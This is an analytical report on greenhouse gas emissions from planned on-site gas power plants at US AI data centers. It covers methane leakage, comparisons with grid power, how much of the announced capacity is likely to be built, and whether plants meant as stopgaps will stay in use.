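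EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the main changes. EPA would end the program under which certified outside monitors report very large leaks, which standard emission factors tend to miss. It would also set separate standards for different kinds of well sites, with one option based on how much a site produces. About 79% of US wells are marginal, meaning they produce little, so lenient standards for them could affect most wells but a much smaller share of production.

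The proposal would also let oil producers burn off the gas that comes up with their oil instead of having to send it all to a sales pipeline. The flares or similar devices they use would destroy 95% of the gas, and the other 5% would escape. EPA argues that pipelines don't reach every producing area, that the 2024 rule would have forced many marginal wells to close, and that its predecessors overestimated how much methane the rule would save. It also points out that some states have their own rules.

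The proposal is not yet final, and the public can comment until at least mid-December. Santarsiero (2026) reports in *How the Oil Industry Is Pushing EPA to 'Effectively Gut' Methane Rules* that Congress has already repealed the rule for collecting a fee on excess methane emissions. Baddour (2026) writes in *After a Decade of Efforts to Regulate Methane* that Trump rolled back or blocked methane limits in both his terms. Federal policy therefore gives no reason to expect leakage to fall by the time most of these plants open. Even a strict version of the rules would not cover engine slip at data centers, because the rules apply only to the oil and gas industry.

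### Whether the 345 million tonnes includes leaks

It is unknown whether BloombergNEF counted upstream methane leaks. The summary of its November study gives the total in CO2-equivalent without a leakage rate or a warming period. BloombergNEF could have used that unit without counting leaks, because burning gas in a turbine also releases traces of methane and nitrous oxide, which add about 0.1%. Its comparison of the plants' effect with US power sector emissions weakly suggests that it left leaks out, because power sector figures normally cover only what power plants themselves release.

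If the 345 million tonnes is only CO2 from burning gas, the plants would use about 125 million tonnes of gas a year. The table adds methane to the 345 million tonnes, with results rounded to the nearest 5 million tonnes. The last row assumes engines burn about a third of the gas, which is consistent with the equipment Cleanview has identified.

| What the total includes | 100 years (million tonnes CO2e) | 20 years (million tonnes CO2e) |
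|---|---|---|
| Burning only | 345 | 345 |
| Burning and 1% upstream leakage | 385 | 450 |
| Burning and 2.3% upstream leakage | 435 | 590 |
| Burning, 2.3% upstream leakage and engine slip | 465 | 680 |

If BloombergNEF's total leaves out upstream methane leaks, adding them at Hausfather's rates would raise it by about 35% using methane's 100-year warming value and nearly double it using the 20-year value. If the total already includes 2.3% leakage at the 100-year value, the plants' CO2 would be about 275 million tonnes, and their total emissions would be about 470 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent using the 20-year value.

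## How much is additional to grid power

Two BloombergNEF figures for the US plants seem to contradict each other. It puts their emissions at 345 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, but also writes that they would increase emissions by the equivalent of 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total. Day and Chediak give that total as 1,485 million tonnes of CO2, and 345 million tonnes is 23% of that.

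BloombergNEF's 10% almost certainly refers to the additional emissions from generating the power on site instead of drawing it from the grid. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, puts that difference at 152 million tonnes, which is more than the Netherlands emits in a year and equals 10.2% of the sector's 2025 total. BloombergNEF's summary doesn't explain how it reached 10%.

The 345 million tonnes are gross emissions, meaning everything the on-site plants would release. The 10% refers to additional emissions, which are gross emissions minus what the grid would emit to supply the same data centers.

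| Quantity | Million tonnes CO2e a year | Share of 2025 US power sector emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Gross emissions of the on-site plants | 345 | 23% |
| Emissions if the grid supplied the same power | 193 | 13% |
| Additional emissions | 152 | 10% |

The 10% is the difference between using on-site plants and using the grid, not growth from 2025. Most of the data centers don't exist yet, so the 193 million tonnes would also be new. If nothing else changed, building all the on-site plants would raise the sector's emissions 23% above their 2025 level, and supplying the data centers from the grid would raise them 13%.

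The two percentages also make the November estimate look lower than the one from August, when Day and Chediak, counting gross emissions, reported a possible 20% increase. On that basis, the estimate rose slightly, from 21% to 23%.

### Testing the comparison against the equipment

BloombergNEF expects on-site power to emit about 1.8 times as much as grid power (345 divided by 193). Hausfather made the same comparison starting from the machines that developers plan to use. His totals, including methane, were 705 kg of CO2-equivalent per MWh for simple-cycle turbines and 740 kg for engines. He compared them with average power in the US and on two large grids, ERCOT (most of Texas) and PJM (parts of 13 states from Illinois to Washington, D.C.).

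Hausfather's estimate of grid emissions includes upstream gas leaks, methane that escapes from coal mines, and the 3% of electricity lost in transmission. The on-site engines and turbines still emit 63% to 80% more than the grid, which implies grid averages of roughly 410 to 430 kg per MWh. On CO2 alone, they emit 31% to 63% more.

BloombergNEF's 79% is near the top of the range when methane is included, and the figure for the planned plants as a group should be somewhat lower because some of them are fuel cells. Weighting each technology by its share of the equipment Cleanview identified gives about 680 kg per MWh, or 57% to 66% more than the grid.

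The grid data probably account for the rest of the difference. Hausfather used 2023 averages, while BloombergNEF's estimate is for 2035. At 680 kg per MWh, on-site power would emit 1.8 times as much as the grid if the grid were about a tenth cleaner than in 2023. That is a modest improvement to expect over twelve years, so BloombergNEF's ratio is plausible and could even be low.

Hausfather also finds that fuel cells and on-site combined-cycle plants would emit only 7% to 10% more than the US grid average. The table applies his percentages to the same amount of electricity in each row, which would produce 193 million tonnes of emissions if it came from the grid.

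| On-site equipment | Emissions above grid average | Gross emissions (million tonnes) | Additional emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells or combined-cycle plants | 7–10% | 207–212 | 14–19 |
| Mix that Cleanview identified | 57–66% | 303–320 | 110–127 |
| Engines and simple-cycle turbines | 63–80% | 315–347 | 122–154 |

Most of the additional emissions come from the type of generator used, and only a small part from leaving the grid. If developers could get combined-cycle turbines or fuel cells for every site, additional emissions would fall by around 90% from BloombergNEF's 152 million tonnes. They would then rise over time, because a grid that adds wind and solar power gets cleaner each year, while an off-grid gas plant emits about as much in its tenth year as in its first. Hausfather points out that gas plants on the grid can reduce their output when cheap renewable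 power is available, but an off-grid plant can do so only if its owner builds renewables on site.

The difference from grid power also varies widely by region. Hausfather repeated the comparison for seven areas where off-grid projects cluster. He used each area's average grid emissions in 2025, including those from imported power, and the leakage rate of the gas basin most likely to supply the area. In six of the seven, engines and simple-cycle turbines emit 36% to 95% more than the local grid. The exception is Cheyenne, Wyoming, where coal generates nearly 60% of the grid's power and the on-site machines emit about as much as the grid average.

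### Average and marginal emissions

Hausfather's percentages compare on-site plants with average grid power, and BloombergNEF's figure of 193 million tonnes appears to use an average too. The average is the grid's total emissions divided by all the electricity it supplies. It is a fair way to divide responsibility among existing customers, but it doesn't show how emissions change when a new customer connects.

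WattTime, a nonprofit that calculates the emissions of electricity use, argues for using marginal emissions rates instead. A marginal rate is the change in emissions when existing power plants respond to a change in demand or new plants are built to meet it.

The two rates can differ a lot because many of the cleanest plants can't raise their output to meet new demand. Nuclear and renewables generate about 40% of US electricity, according to Newsroom America, but a nuclear plant already runs almost constantly and a solar farm produces only what the sunlight allows. The plants that can increase their output mostly burn gas or coal.

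US power generation emitted an average of 0.34 tonnes of CO2 per MWh in 2025. If practically all of those emissions came from the 60% of generation that is mostly fossil-fueled, that portion averaged about 0.56 tonnes per MWh. The on-site equipment Cleanview identified would emit about 0.52 tonnes per MWh. The grid's lower average is therefore due entirely to nuclear and renewable power, and a new data center benefits from it only if its demand leads to more nuclear or renewable generation.

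WattTime compares the effect of building a 100 MW data center that runs at 95% of its capacity in northern Virginia, on the PJM grid, with building one in Texas. Such a data center would use about 832,000 MWh a year. Supplying it with grid power would emit about 280,000 tonnes of CO2 at the national average rate. If existing gas plants increased their output to supply it, they would emit about 365,000 tonnes, at the 0.44 tonnes per MWh typical of US gas plants. On-site simple-cycle turbines would emit about 485,000 tonnes, which is 205,000 more than grid power by the average method and 120,000 more by the marginal method.

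If coal plants supplied most of the extra power, the result would reverse, and even simple-cycle turbines would be cleaner. Bituminous coal emits 76% more CO2 than gas for the same heat, and coal plants aren't efficient enough to make up for it.

### What added demand does to the grid

An estimate of the marginal rate over several years has to include both the extra output of existing plants and the new plants built to meet demand. In *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers*, written for the research firm Rhodium Group, Carter, King and colleagues (2026) modeled both. They compared a baseline forecast with a case in which data center demand grows 30% faster until 2030 and 25% faster until 2035. Data centers use the equivalent of 10% of US generation in 2030 and 12% in 2035 in the baseline, and 14% and 18% in the faster case.

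Both cases were run under three sets of market conditions. In the low-emissions scenario, clean technology costs fall rapidly and fossil fuel prices are fairly high. In the high-emissions scenario, fossil fuels are very cheap and clean technology progresses more slowly. The third scenario is in between.

The market conditions make little difference to what developers build by 2030. Grid backlogs and a shortage of gas turbines leave too little time to add many plants beyond those already planned, so existing gas and coal plants run more and meet 55% to 85% of the extra demand. By 2035, developers have had time to respond, and in the low-emissions scenario higher demand more than doubles the solar capacity they add. In the high-emissions scenario, most of the new capacity burns gas.

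With faster data center growth, power sector emissions in 2035 are 6% higher than the baseline in the low-emissions scenario and 13% higher in the high-emissions scenario. Emissions are still 6% to 22% lower than in 2024 because the rest of the sector keeps getting cleaner.

Dividing the extra emissions by the extra electricity gives a rough marginal rate. The midpoint of the emissions range for 2030 rises by about 120 million tonnes. For 2035, emissions rise by 61 million tonnes in the low-emissions scenario (from 1,024 to 1,085 million) and by 148 million in the high-emissions scenario (from 1,160 to 1,308 million). If baseline US generation rises from 4,429 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to about 4,700 TWh in 2030 and 5,000 TWh in 2035, the data centers' shares imply extra demand of about 220 TWh in 2030 and 365 TWh in 2035.

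| Year and scenario | Extra emissions (million tonnes) | Extra electricity (TWh) | Marginal rate (tonnes per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, midpoint of all scenarios | 120 | 220 | 0.55 |
| 2035, low emissions | 61 | 365 | 0.17 |
| 2035, high emissions | 148 | 365 | 0.40 |

These rates are approximate, especially the one for 2030. Carter and colleagues round the data centers' shares to whole percentages, so rounding alone could put the 2030 rate anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.74 tonnes per MWh. Coal must account for a good part of that rate, since gas plants meeting 85% of the extra demand at the current US average emission rate for gas would give only 0.37 tonnes per MWh.

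Even at the bottom of that range, the 2030 rate is well above the grid's 2025 average of 0.34 and not far below the 0.52 of the planned on-site equipment. Moving a data center from on-site gas to the grid in the next few years might therefore save very little CO2, and could increase emissions where coal plants supply the extra power. This weakens the argument that grid power is cleaner, because developers are choosing on-site gas to get power in those years.

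The grid's emissions advantage over on-site gas is larger in the 2030s, though it depends on what gets built. For the same extra power, the on-site plants would emit about three times as much as the grid in the low-emissions scenario, but only about 30% more in the high-emissions scenario.

Carter and colleagues assumed normal market and policy conditions for power developers. They note that turbulent trade policy and the Trump administration's attempts to slow wind and solar development make the low-emissions scenario less likely. But they expect companies' commitments to buy clean electricity to offset some of the increase. Corporate buyers of all kinds contracted for around 130 GW of clean power between 2014 and 2025, equal to at least 4% of US generation.

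Clean power purchases are a reason to connect data centers to the grid only if companies buy more clean power for data centers on the grid than for those off it. A company that powers its data center with on-site gas can still pay for a solar farm elsewhere, and the solar farm reduces emissions just as much.

### New gas plants and delayed coal closures

Data centers already appear to be bringing new gas plants onto the grid. The utility that will serve Meta's data center in Louisiana increased its planned gas plants from three to ten as the project expanded, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes another MIT Technology Review article. This data center counts as grid-connected, but much of the additional power for it will come from gas.

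In August the grid operator PJM accepted 715 proposed power projects into its queue. They total more than 200 GW of capacity, nearly half of it from gas plants. Kevin Kircher, an energy modeler at Purdue University, calculated that building them all would raise the fossil-fuel share on PJM's grid from 61% to 67%. Developers will probably drop many of the projects, and not all of them are for data centers. Still, the queue includes almost 100 GW of gas, more than half the capacity of all the on-site plants BloombergNEF counts in the United States.

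Some rules meant to speed up grid connections could add more gas power. Under what BloombergNEF calls "bring your own generation", a data center gets onto the grid faster if its developer pays for new power plants to offset its demand. BloombergNEF warns that in many parts of the US, developers can meet this condition by investing in gas. Ireland's rules are also likely to encourage gas plants, but developers there have to match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy.

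Data center demand and tax credits are also driving record additions of US clean power, according to BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026), with gas competing to supply the new load. But capacity is a poor guide to emissions. In BloombergNEF's 2025 global outlook, renewables and storage make up more than half of the capacity needed for data centers by 2035, yet almost two-thirds of the additional electricity comes from fossil fuels, according to Energy Connects' *AI to Prop Up Fossil Fuels and Slow Emissions Decline, BNEF Says*. One reason is that data centers could extend the life of existing coal and gas plants, which generate far more electricity per gigawatt than solar farms.

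In Cheyenne, the additional emissions from on-site gas depend on how the local utility would have powered a new data center instead. If it built a combined-cycle plant, on-site engines and turbines would emit 55% to 64% more than that plant, by Hausfather's figures. If it kept open a coal plant that it would otherwise have closed, on-site gas would probably be cleaner. On-site gas emissions are roughly even with Cheyenne's grid average, but that comparison doesn't reflect either case.

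A new combined-cycle plant on the grid is a reasonable comparison for much of the country, since utilities would often build one. Compared with such plants, the planned on-site equipment would emit about 80 million additional tonnes a year, counting only CO2. The increase would be nearer 115 million tonnes using Hausfather's figures, which include methane and assume more efficient combined-cycle plants. Both estimates are well below 152 million tonnes.

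The next table converts each comparison into a national total. The totals are based on gross emissions of 345 million tonnes and an on-site emission factor of 0.52 tonnes per MWh, which together imply about 663 TWh of electricity a year. Results are rounded to the nearest 5 million tonnes, except for BloombergNEF's own.

| Source of the power if not on-site gas | Tonnes of CO2 per MWh | Grid emissions (million tonnes) | Additional emissions (million tonnes) |
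|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, as BloombergNEF estimated it | 0.29 | 193 | 152 |
| Average US grid in 2025 | 0.34 | 220 | 125 |
| New combined-cycle plants on the grid | 0.40 | 265 | 80 |
| Grid's response to added demand, 2030 | 0.55 | 365 | −20 |
| Grid's response in 2035, high emissions | 0.40 | 270 | 75 |
| Grid's response in 2035, low emissions | 0.17 | 110 | 235 |

The negative figure for 2030 means that on-site gas would emit slightly less than the grid. The difference is small enough to treat as zero, given how rough the marginal rate is, and developers will not have finished the whole pipeline by then. The 2035 results also extrapolate from Rhodium's modeling, because 663 TWh is nearly twice the extra demand that Carter and colleagues studied. To supply that much more power, the grid might rely more heavily on old coal and gas plants.

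BloombergNEF's 152 million tonnes is roughly midway between the two results for 2035. It is a reasonable central estimate for that year, but a poor estimate for the years before 2030.

On-site plants could also change the grid's emissions even if they aren't connected to it. Matthias Fripp of Energy Innovation told MIT Technology Review that greater demand for gas could raise its price, which might affect electricity prices. Higher gas prices would encourage utilities to burn more coal in the short term and build more wind and solar in the longer term. None of the comparisons in the table includes this effect, which could increase or reduce emissions.

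### When the grid cannot connect the data center

Subtracting grid emissions makes sense only if the data center would otherwise have used grid power. Without on-site power, a developer who had to wait years for a grid connection would have no data center running in the meantime, and so no emissions from its electricity use. For those years, all of the on-site plant's emissions are additional.

Suppose an on-site plant runs for 20 years and the grid could have connected the data center after five. At BloombergNEF's averages, each gigawatt of gas capacity emits 2.1 million tonnes a year, of which 0.9 million is additional to grid power. All emissions from the first five years, about 10.5 million tonnes, would be additional, as would about 14 million tonnes from the other fifteen. In total, 24 million of the 42 million tonnes emitted would be additional, or 58%, compared with 44% in BloombergNEF's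 calculation. With a ten-year wait, the share would be 72%.

The additional share could be even higher if many data centers are competing for a limited number of grid connections. That seems likely, since BloombergNEF expects data center capacity to grow faster than the grid has ever connected it. When one developer leaves the queue to build a gas plant, the grid company can connect the next applicant sooner. The grid then supplies as many data centers as it would have anyway, so the on-site plant's emissions are additional. As long as connections are the bottleneck, the true effect of the whole pipeline is closer to the gross figure of 345 million tonnes than to 152 million.

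This argument assumes that the computing would not happen elsewhere. A company that has already ordered chips will want to use them, and if it can't get power at one site, it may install them at another. The additional emissions from the on-site plant would then depend on how the second site's electricity is generated. BloombergNEF notes that some emerging markets can connect data centers fairly quickly but rely heavily on coal. If a project moved from on-site gas in Texas to a coal-heavy grid abroad, US emissions would fall but global emissions could rise.

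## How much will be built, and how long it will run

BloombergNEF's estimates of 345 million tonnes of gross emissions and 152 million tonnes of additional emissions both assume that developers build every plant on its US list. So far they have built very little of that capacity. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported Cleanview's latest count as 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction. The total of 20.7 GW is 18% of the roughly 115 GW Cleanview tracks and 13% of BloombergNEF's 165 GW.

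### Operating, under construction, dated and speculative

Cleanview published a fuller breakdown in June, when its list came to about 90 GW.

| Status in June 2026 | Projects | Capacity (GW) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 | 2% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 | 1% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 | 36% |
| Announced only | 33 | 53.3 | 60% |

Some of the permitted projects are less certain to be built than they appear. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas whose developer paid a $900 fee and had a permit within four weeks. Such a permit confirms that the equipment meets standard emission limits, but the developer may still have no tenant, finance or gas. Another Texas campus, Nexus Hubbard, has applied for an air permit covering 5,230 MW but has contracted for enough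 gas to run only about 750 MW. More gas contracts may follow, but until they do, a tracker that takes its capacity from the permit application would count about seven times what the site could run.

"Under construction" is also ambiguous. In its table, Cleanview counts only power plants under construction, which total 1.1 GW. Elsewhere in the same report it gives 7.8 GW, which includes any site where builders are working on the data center, even if no generators have arrived. BloombergNEF counted about 7.5 GW under construction in March, according to Bloomberg Law.

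This makes it hard to say how fast construction has grown. Thomas wrote in October that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. But neither of the June construction figures, multiplied by four, comes close to 15.8 GW. Cleanview rebuilt its tracker in the meantime and probably revised its June figure to about 4 GW. The rise in operating capacity is easier to trust, and it has exceeded Cleanview's forecast. In June the firm expected about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. The November count of 4.9 GW has almost reached the bottom of the 2027 range a year early.

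In its July outlook, BloombergNEF found target start-up dates for only 56% of the capacity then on the US list, or about 69 of 124 GW. It called 50 GW of the rest speculative, with no timeline.

Holbrook and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis count equipment orders rather than announcements. They track 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis has some stake in a high number because it sells this data and has argued for a year that energy experts underrate on-site gas. Even so, orders backed by deposits are much better evidence of what will be built than press releases are.

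If a project is cancelled, its turbine order can still be resold. Holbrook and colleagues describe a growing resale market for turbines, supplied partly by failed projects and partly by speculators who ordered machines without having a site. One buyer paid 16% above the original price to take over a delivery slot, or 46% above it with all costs included. At such prices, a turbine from a cancelled project will probably end up at another data center, so the cancellation will prevent few emissions.

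BloombergNEF's July outlook also estimated that developers would have to build 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 to reach the forecast of 194 GW of data centers nationwide, if the grid never connects more than 10 GW of data centers a year, the most it has connected in a year so far. The 48 GW is the amount needed to reach the forecast, not a prediction of what will be built. Krawczyk gives the record as 7 GW a year, and at that rate the need would rise to roughly 75 GW over nine years. Krawczyk reports that BloombergNEF expected on-site plants to fall 19 GW short in that case.

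Demand could also turn out higher. BloombergNEF calculated from projected chip sales that US demand for data center capacity might be 63 GW above its main forecast by 2033. It did not think developers had announced enough credible on-site gas power to supply that, though some of the speculative 50 GW might meet part of it.

### What stands in the way

Financing is the first obstacle, before any of the physical problems. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for a 1 GW off-grid data center costs about $5 billion. Lenders want a long contract with a reliable customer before they provide the money. Customers want a credible completion date before they sign, and the developer can't offer one without money for equipment deposits.

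Project Matador, Fermi America's planned complex in Texas, is stalled. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that Fermi America's website described the project as under construction, while satellite images showed no noticeable building work for months. Fermi had not signed a tenant, so it could not raise the money for the project.

Many other developers are new to the business. BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data center were developing 52 of the 100 largest US projects, totaling 87 GW. Experienced firms are also attempting much bigger sites than before. The median project among those 100 is 8.7 times the size of the largest its developer has completed. These figures cover data centers with any kind of power supply, but a first-time developer planning on-site power also has to learn how to build a power station.

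Gas turbines are in short supply, but engines are easier to get. The American Public Power Association reports lead times of five to seven years for turbines, and Holbrook and colleagues say the main manufacturers have no free slots until after 2030. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, plans to produce about 10 GW of them annually by 2030, up from 3.5 GW in 2025. The turbine backlog will therefore affect which machines developers install more than how many.

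Labor may be harder to expand. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that US data center construction will be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. Electricians do about 30% of the work on site, and an engine plant needs electricians from the same pool. Tim Hade of the energy company Voltus told Latitude Media that building a private grid big enough for a data center is harder than forecasters assume, because too few people have the electrical skills.

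On-site gas plants are hard to run partly because AI training makes power demand fluctuate rapidly. On the public grid, thousands of generators and customers smooth out these swings. At xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, according to Holbrook and colleagues, demand swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts, and xAI had to install 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* describes outages at two other sites. One in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI, reportedly went down for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. At a smaller data center in Virginia, the turbines failed for 24 hours and the operator fell back on diesel generators. Such outages reduce how much gas a plant burns, but emissions from backup diesel offset some of that reduction.

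Local opposition can hold up even a project with rich backers. The developer of Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus for Oracle and OpenAI, planned two turbine plants, each with a pollution limit just under the 250 tons a year that triggers a full federal review. The state regulator replied that it could not in practice enforce limits so close to the threshold. After about 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells. In July the state's top land official rejected the gas pipeline, and in August the state's Supreme Court suspended the new permit proceedings. Holbrook and colleagues still expected gas to arrive in spring 2027 and the full 2.45 GW to be running by mid-2028, if the remaining approvals came through.

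Latitude Media reported in July that 15 state legislatures had considered temporary bans on new data centers, and that nearly half of those bans had already failed. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had just imposed the first statewide moratorium, for up to a year. These measures have probably had little effect on planned gas capacity so far, because Cleanview finds 83% of on-site capacity in five states and describes the leading ones as mostly Republican-run, with rules that favor fast development.

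The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that on-site power was "a flimsy way to deploy AI" and predicted that much of the announced capacity would never be built. He is probably right about the announced total, but at projects with tenants and financing, the obstacles have mostly caused delays and changes of equipment. Nebius, which is building a data center in New Jersey for Microsoft, had trouble getting permits for its gas engines and, like Project Jupiter, switched to fuel cells. By Hausfather's figures, fuel cells emit only slightly more than the average grid, so in these two cases the opposition has cut emissions without stopping either project.

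### Emissions if developers build only part of the list

BloombergNEF has published an emissions total only for the complete US list. The other totals in the table are capacity multiplied by the same average of 2.1 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent per gigawatt.

| Plants that run | Capacity (GW) | Gross emissions (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating or under construction in autumn 2026 (Cleanview) | 20.7 | 43 |
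| Needed by 2035 if the grid connects 10 GW a year (BloombergNEF) | 48 | 100 |
| With a target date in July 2026 (BloombergNEF) | 69 | 145 |
| With binding equipment orders (Holbrook and colleagues) | 75 | 157 |
| All announced in the US (BloombergNEF) | 165 | 345 |

The three middle rows measure different things (need, dates and orders), and none is a forecast of gas plants. But their estimates all fall between 48 and 75 GW, which is somewhat reassuring. It seems reasonable to expect 30% to 45% of the announced capacity by the mid-2030s, with gross emissions of 100 to 157 million tonnes a year. The total could be higher if demand follows chip sales, or lower if grid connections speed up.

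The average of 2.1 million tonnes is probably least accurate for the 20.7 GW in the first row. The plants that developers have rushed to finish include many simple-cycle turbines that power a site day and night. If all 20.7 GW emitted at the maximum rate in the Texas permit filings, about 4.5 million tonnes per gigawatt, the total would be 93 million tonnes.

The emissions estimate for 48 GW could also be too low. BloombergNEF derives the 48 GW from the power that data centers need, but the average of 2.1 million tonnes per GW a year is calculated from a list that may include spare generators. If developers have to install 30% more capacity than the data centers use at their peak, they would need about 62 GW of generators to supply 48 GW, which at that average would emit about 130 million tonnes a year.

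Cancelling a plant saves all of its emissions only if the computing doesn't get its power from somewhere else.

### The lock-in argument

Annual emissions matter less for the climate than how many years they continue, because CO2 accumulates in the air. BloombergNEF regards this as the bigger danger and writes that "economics may encourage them to keep operating well into the future", even though developers intend many of the plants to be temporary. The argument has three premises:

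1. Developers build a gas plant to power a data center until a grid connection arrives.
2. Once they have paid for the plant, running it costs less than buying the same electricity from the grid.
3. The grid connection lets them stop running the plant but doesn't oblige them to.

If all three hold, many owners will keep burning gas after the wait that justified the plant has ended. Sahota, a commentator quoted in ITPro's *Gas-powered data centers*, similarly says that "bridges tend to turn into highways," meaning that plants built as a stopgap tend to stay in use.

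BloombergNEF expects most data centers to have a grid connection eventually, according to Latitude Media, but Cleanview lists two campuses that plan no utility connection. Joule in Utah has ordered 4 GW of engines, and Monarch in West Virginia has ordered 2 GW. Those plants will run for as long as the data centers do, even without lock-in.

The second premise depends mostly on the price of gas, because the money spent on the machines is gone whether they run or not. *The marathon* (2026), a study by the Dutch bank Rabobank, assumes gas at $3.50 per million Btu and compares the cost of on-site power with an average industrial grid price of about $86 per MWh. Multiplying that gas price by EIA's heat rates gives the cost of the fuel alone.

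| Plant type | Fuel cost at $3.50 gas ($ per MWh) | Gas price at which fuel alone costs as much as grid power ($ per million Btu) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbine | 38 | 7.8 |
| Reciprocating engine | 31 | 9.6 |
| Combined-cycle plant | 26 | 11.4 |

Even for the least efficient turbine, the gas needed to generate a unit of electricity costs less than half the grid price of that unit. Maintenance adds to the running cost, but gas would have to become much more expensive before an owner lost money on every hour the plant ran.

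How much an owner saves by running the plant also depends on the utility's tariff. In Ohio, Cleanview reports, the utility AEP requires new data centers to pay, for 12 years, for at least 85% of the capacity they request. A data center there would owe most of its capacity charges even if it kept using its own generators, so running them would mainly save the part of the bill that varies with use. Depending on the size of that part, grid power could easily be cheaper. Tariffs like this are meant to protect other customers from paying for unused power lines, but they also weaken the incentive to keep burning gas on site once the grid is available.

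The third premise is the hardest to dispute, because a grid connection doesn't require an owner to close a plant, though a permit or contract might. A company short of electricity may even use both sources to run more computers. If demand grows as fast as BloombergNEF expects, this could be the main way that plants built as a bridge to grid power become permanent, even if on-site power isn't cheap.

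### Cost, backup and resale

On-site power costs more than grid power at the start, and the most common reply is that owners will therefore drop it when they can. Fowlie (2026), in *Buying Time, Burning Gas*, cites a reported $140 to $160 per MWh for Meta's ten-year contract with the pipeline company Williams in Ohio. Rabobank's *The sprint* gives $100 to $165 per MWh for on-site power nationally, against $90 to $95 for the grid. Curcio (2026), in *Beyond the Grid*, concluded that none of nine on-site technologies was cheaper than delivered grid power. In Curcio's model, a combined-cycle plant generates power for $47 per MWh, but the cost rises to about $114 when everything the site needs is included, such as the charges for keeping the grid on standby.

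These comparisons use full costs, so they are relevant to what a developer should build. Lock-in concerns an owner who has already built the plant, for whom the purchase price no longer matters. The standby charges among Curcio's extra costs continue after construction, so they are a better argument against lock-in than the headline total.

The price of electricity may not influence data center owners much. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* finds that on-site gas can cost twice as much as grid power and still add costs equal to only 2% to 6% of a data center's revenue. Once the grid connection arrives, the owner no longer has to pay extra to get power sooner, but saving a few percent of revenue is little reason to switch quickly, particularly if switching risks an interruption.

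Owners could stop using engines and turbines adapted from aircraft more because of age than price. Rabobank's model spreads the full cost of each machine over the electricity it has produced so far. For engines, the average falls from $107 per MWh after five years to the $80s by year nine, then jumps back to around $100 in year ten, when the engines need rebuilding. The owner can still avoid that expense, and might well do so if the data center has a grid connection. But the ten-year cycle assumes that the engines run almost constantly. Holbrook and colleagues report that a Caterpillar engine needs a major overhaul every 80,000 running hours. A site that shared the work among many spare engines might run each one only 4,000 hours a year, and would not face that decision for 20 years.

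In Rabobank's model, the average cost of power from a combined-cycle plant falls from $101 per MWh if it runs for five years to about $55 if it runs for 15, well below today's grid price. These plants are also heavy and built for one site, so an owner can't easily move them. Rabobank finds long-term plants mainly in places with weak grids and plenty of gas, such as Wyoming, New Mexico and west Texas. Project Jade in Wyoming, for example, will have its own gas pipeline for a 1.8 GW campus that could grow to 10 GW.

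It is unclear how common combined-cycle plants will be. They make up 26% of the roughly 40 GW of on-site gas with known equipment in S&P Global data cited by Rabobank, but practically none of the equipment Cleanview identified. S&P Global may be counting large plants at sites that also have a grid connection. If its figure is more accurate, the planned plants would emit somewhat less per MWh than Cleanview's data suggests, but more of them would last for decades.

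After the bridge period, smaller machines can stay as backup, which saves the owner from buying the diesel generators that data centers normally keep for emergencies, or they can move to another site. GE Vernova says it can install one of its trailer-mounted 35 MW turbines in 14 days, and given the resale market, a seller should have no trouble finding a buyer. Rabobank says many suppliers of temporary power write termination clauses into their contracts.

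Using the generators only for backup reduces emissions, because they then run for only a few days a year. A turbine that moves to a new site keeps running, so five years at each of five data centers produces the same emissions as 25 years at the first. Moving it helps the climate only if the second developer would otherwise have bought a new turbine. Because factories are sold out for years, a used turbine is more likely to power a data center that couldn't have opened as soon without it.

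### What operators have done once connected

There is very little evidence yet on how long on-site plants will run, since probably four-fifths of the operating capacity in the latest count is less than two years old. The best-known case is xAI's Colossus 1, which started on mobile turbines in 2024 and now has a grid connection. Holbrook and colleagues say its generators have moved into a backup role, and Fowlie reports that turbines have moved to Colossus 2, a few miles away. So the first site did rely on gas only until it the grid could take over, more or less as the replies to the lock-in argument predict.

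Connecting one data center to the grid has not reduced xAI's use of gas overall. The power plant for Colossus 2 is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let the turbines run for up to 12 months as temporary equipment without an air permit. In March 2026 the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant there with 41 turbines. By June, the two sites had about 1.5 GW of turbines running, three-quarters of the on-site capacity Cleanview then counted as operating. Elon Musk has also bought APR Energy, which has more than a gigawatt of mobile generators.

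Other operators have only plans:

- In Abilene, the developer Crusoe is building about 1 GW of gas generation to start training AI models before the full grid connection is ready. Cleanview expects the turbines to become backup once the connection proves reliable.
- In El Paso, 813 small gas generators with a total of 366 MW will supply only Meta's data center for five years. The local utility will then probably seek approval to connect the plant to its own network. The plant would outlive its purpose as a bridge, but as part of the public grid, where it would compete with other power stations.
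- In Bowling Green, Ohio, Meta has a ten-year contract for a 350 MW plant a few hundred feet from a large substation. Meta has promised to pay for new grid infrastructure, so a connection seems likely, possibly before the contract ends.
- In Sterling, Virginia, Vantage Data Centers has run entirely on its own turbines since September 2025. It plans to connect eventually, but the utility told it to expect a wait of many years.

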